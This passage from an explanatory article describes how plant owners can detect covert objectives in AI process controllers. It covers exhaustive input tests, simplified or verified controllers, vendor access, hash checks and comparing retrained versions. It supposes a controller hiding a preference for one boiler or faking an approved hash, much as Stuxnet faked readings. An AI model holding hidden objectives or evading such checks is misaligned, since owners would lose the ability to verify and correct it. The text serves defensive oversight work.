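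Few plants consist entirely of identical pairs of equipment, but most have inputs that shouldn't affect the controller's commands. If changing the time of day changes a valve command while every process reading stays the same, someone should find out why.

Engineers can test a small policy on nearly every combination of inputs. With four inputs and 100 values of each, there are 100 million combinations, which a computer that tests a million a second would finish in under two minutes. That would reveal a preference that appears only when demand exceeds 110 t/h, even if demand had never been that high. A large policy has too many combinations to test. With the 52 signals of the Tennessee Eastman plant, trying just one high and one low value of each would take the same computer about 140 years. Engineers would have to choose which combinations to try, and could miss one that would reveal a covert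 objective.

### Controllers simple enough to read

Owners can avoid some of this work by giving the learned part of the controller fewer choices. For example, if the AI decided only how much steam the boilers should make in total, and a few lines of ordinary code divided that equally between them, the AI could not favour either boiler.

Engineers can also formally verify code this simple, using a computer-checked proof to show that a property holds for every possible input. Verifying large programs used to take years of expert work, but an article listed on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page argues that language models are making it feasible on a much larger scale. But a proof covers only the property someone chose. A proof that the controller never commands more than 12 bar would still be valid for a controller that holds the boilers at 60/40.

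Engineers can also approximate the trained policy with a short formula, as Zhou and colleagues do, and then run the plant on the formula instead of the policy. The approximation error no longer matters, because the formula the engineers read is the one that controls the valves.

A readable controller can waste more fuel than the covert objective it prevents. One that burned 1% more fuel than the AI would waste about 657 tonnes a year, nearly four times the 175 tonnes lost to the 60/40 split. At Yokkaichi, the simpler controllers couldn't run the column. An owner might still accept the extra fuel use to guard against an objective more harmful than favouring a boiler, especially in equipment where a hidden preference could hurt someone.

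### Getting a copy and knowing it is the right one

Most of these methods require access that only the vendor can give. Contag and colleagues got many of their documents from car-tuning websites and couldn't be completely sure they were authentic. Plant owners are unlikely to have even a source like that, so they need to secure access in the purchase contract. A vendor that won't hand over its source code might let an independent inspector read it under a confidentiality agreement. Swapping the boilers' readings requires only a copy of the deployed policy, which reveals much less than the source code.

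The inspector needs the settings as well as the code. Bosch appears to have written all the engine code, while the carmakers chose the settings that adapted it to each model. Of the 406 files in which CurveDiff found a defeat device, 73 had every distance check disabled. An inspector who saw only the code could not have distinguished these files from those with an active check.

Once an inspector has approved a version, the owner has to confirm that the plant is running it. The usual method is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters even one digit of the file, the hash changes. The owner records the hash of the approved program, weights and settings, and compares it with the hash of what is in the controller. But a tampered-with controller could report the approved hash, much as Stuxnet showed operators normal readings. It is safer to read the memory through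 a separate connection, or to reload the approved files from the owner's copy at each maintenance stop. The owner can also compare the live commands with those of a frozen copy.

Engineers have to repeat the inspection each time the controller is retrained. If the vendor updates it every month, a 34-day set of tests will still be running when the next version arrives. Engineers can save time by feeding the old and new versions the same year of readings and examining only the cases where their commands differ. They should compare each new version with the one they first approved as well as with the previous one. Twelve updates that each moved 0.5 t/h from boiler B to boiler A would look harmless one at a time, but together they would shift 6 t/h.

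None of this works well for a language-model agent that runs on the vendor's servers. The owner can't calculate a hash of weights held elsewhere, and the hash wouldn't cover what the agent reads during a shift. Anthropic's page also lists progress on "provable inference" for language models, which might eventually let customers check which model they are using. For now, an owner can keep a fixed set of control problems, send them to the agent at irregular intervals and look for changes in its answers. A large change would suggest that the vendor had replaced the model, but ordinary variation between answers could easily hide a small new preference.
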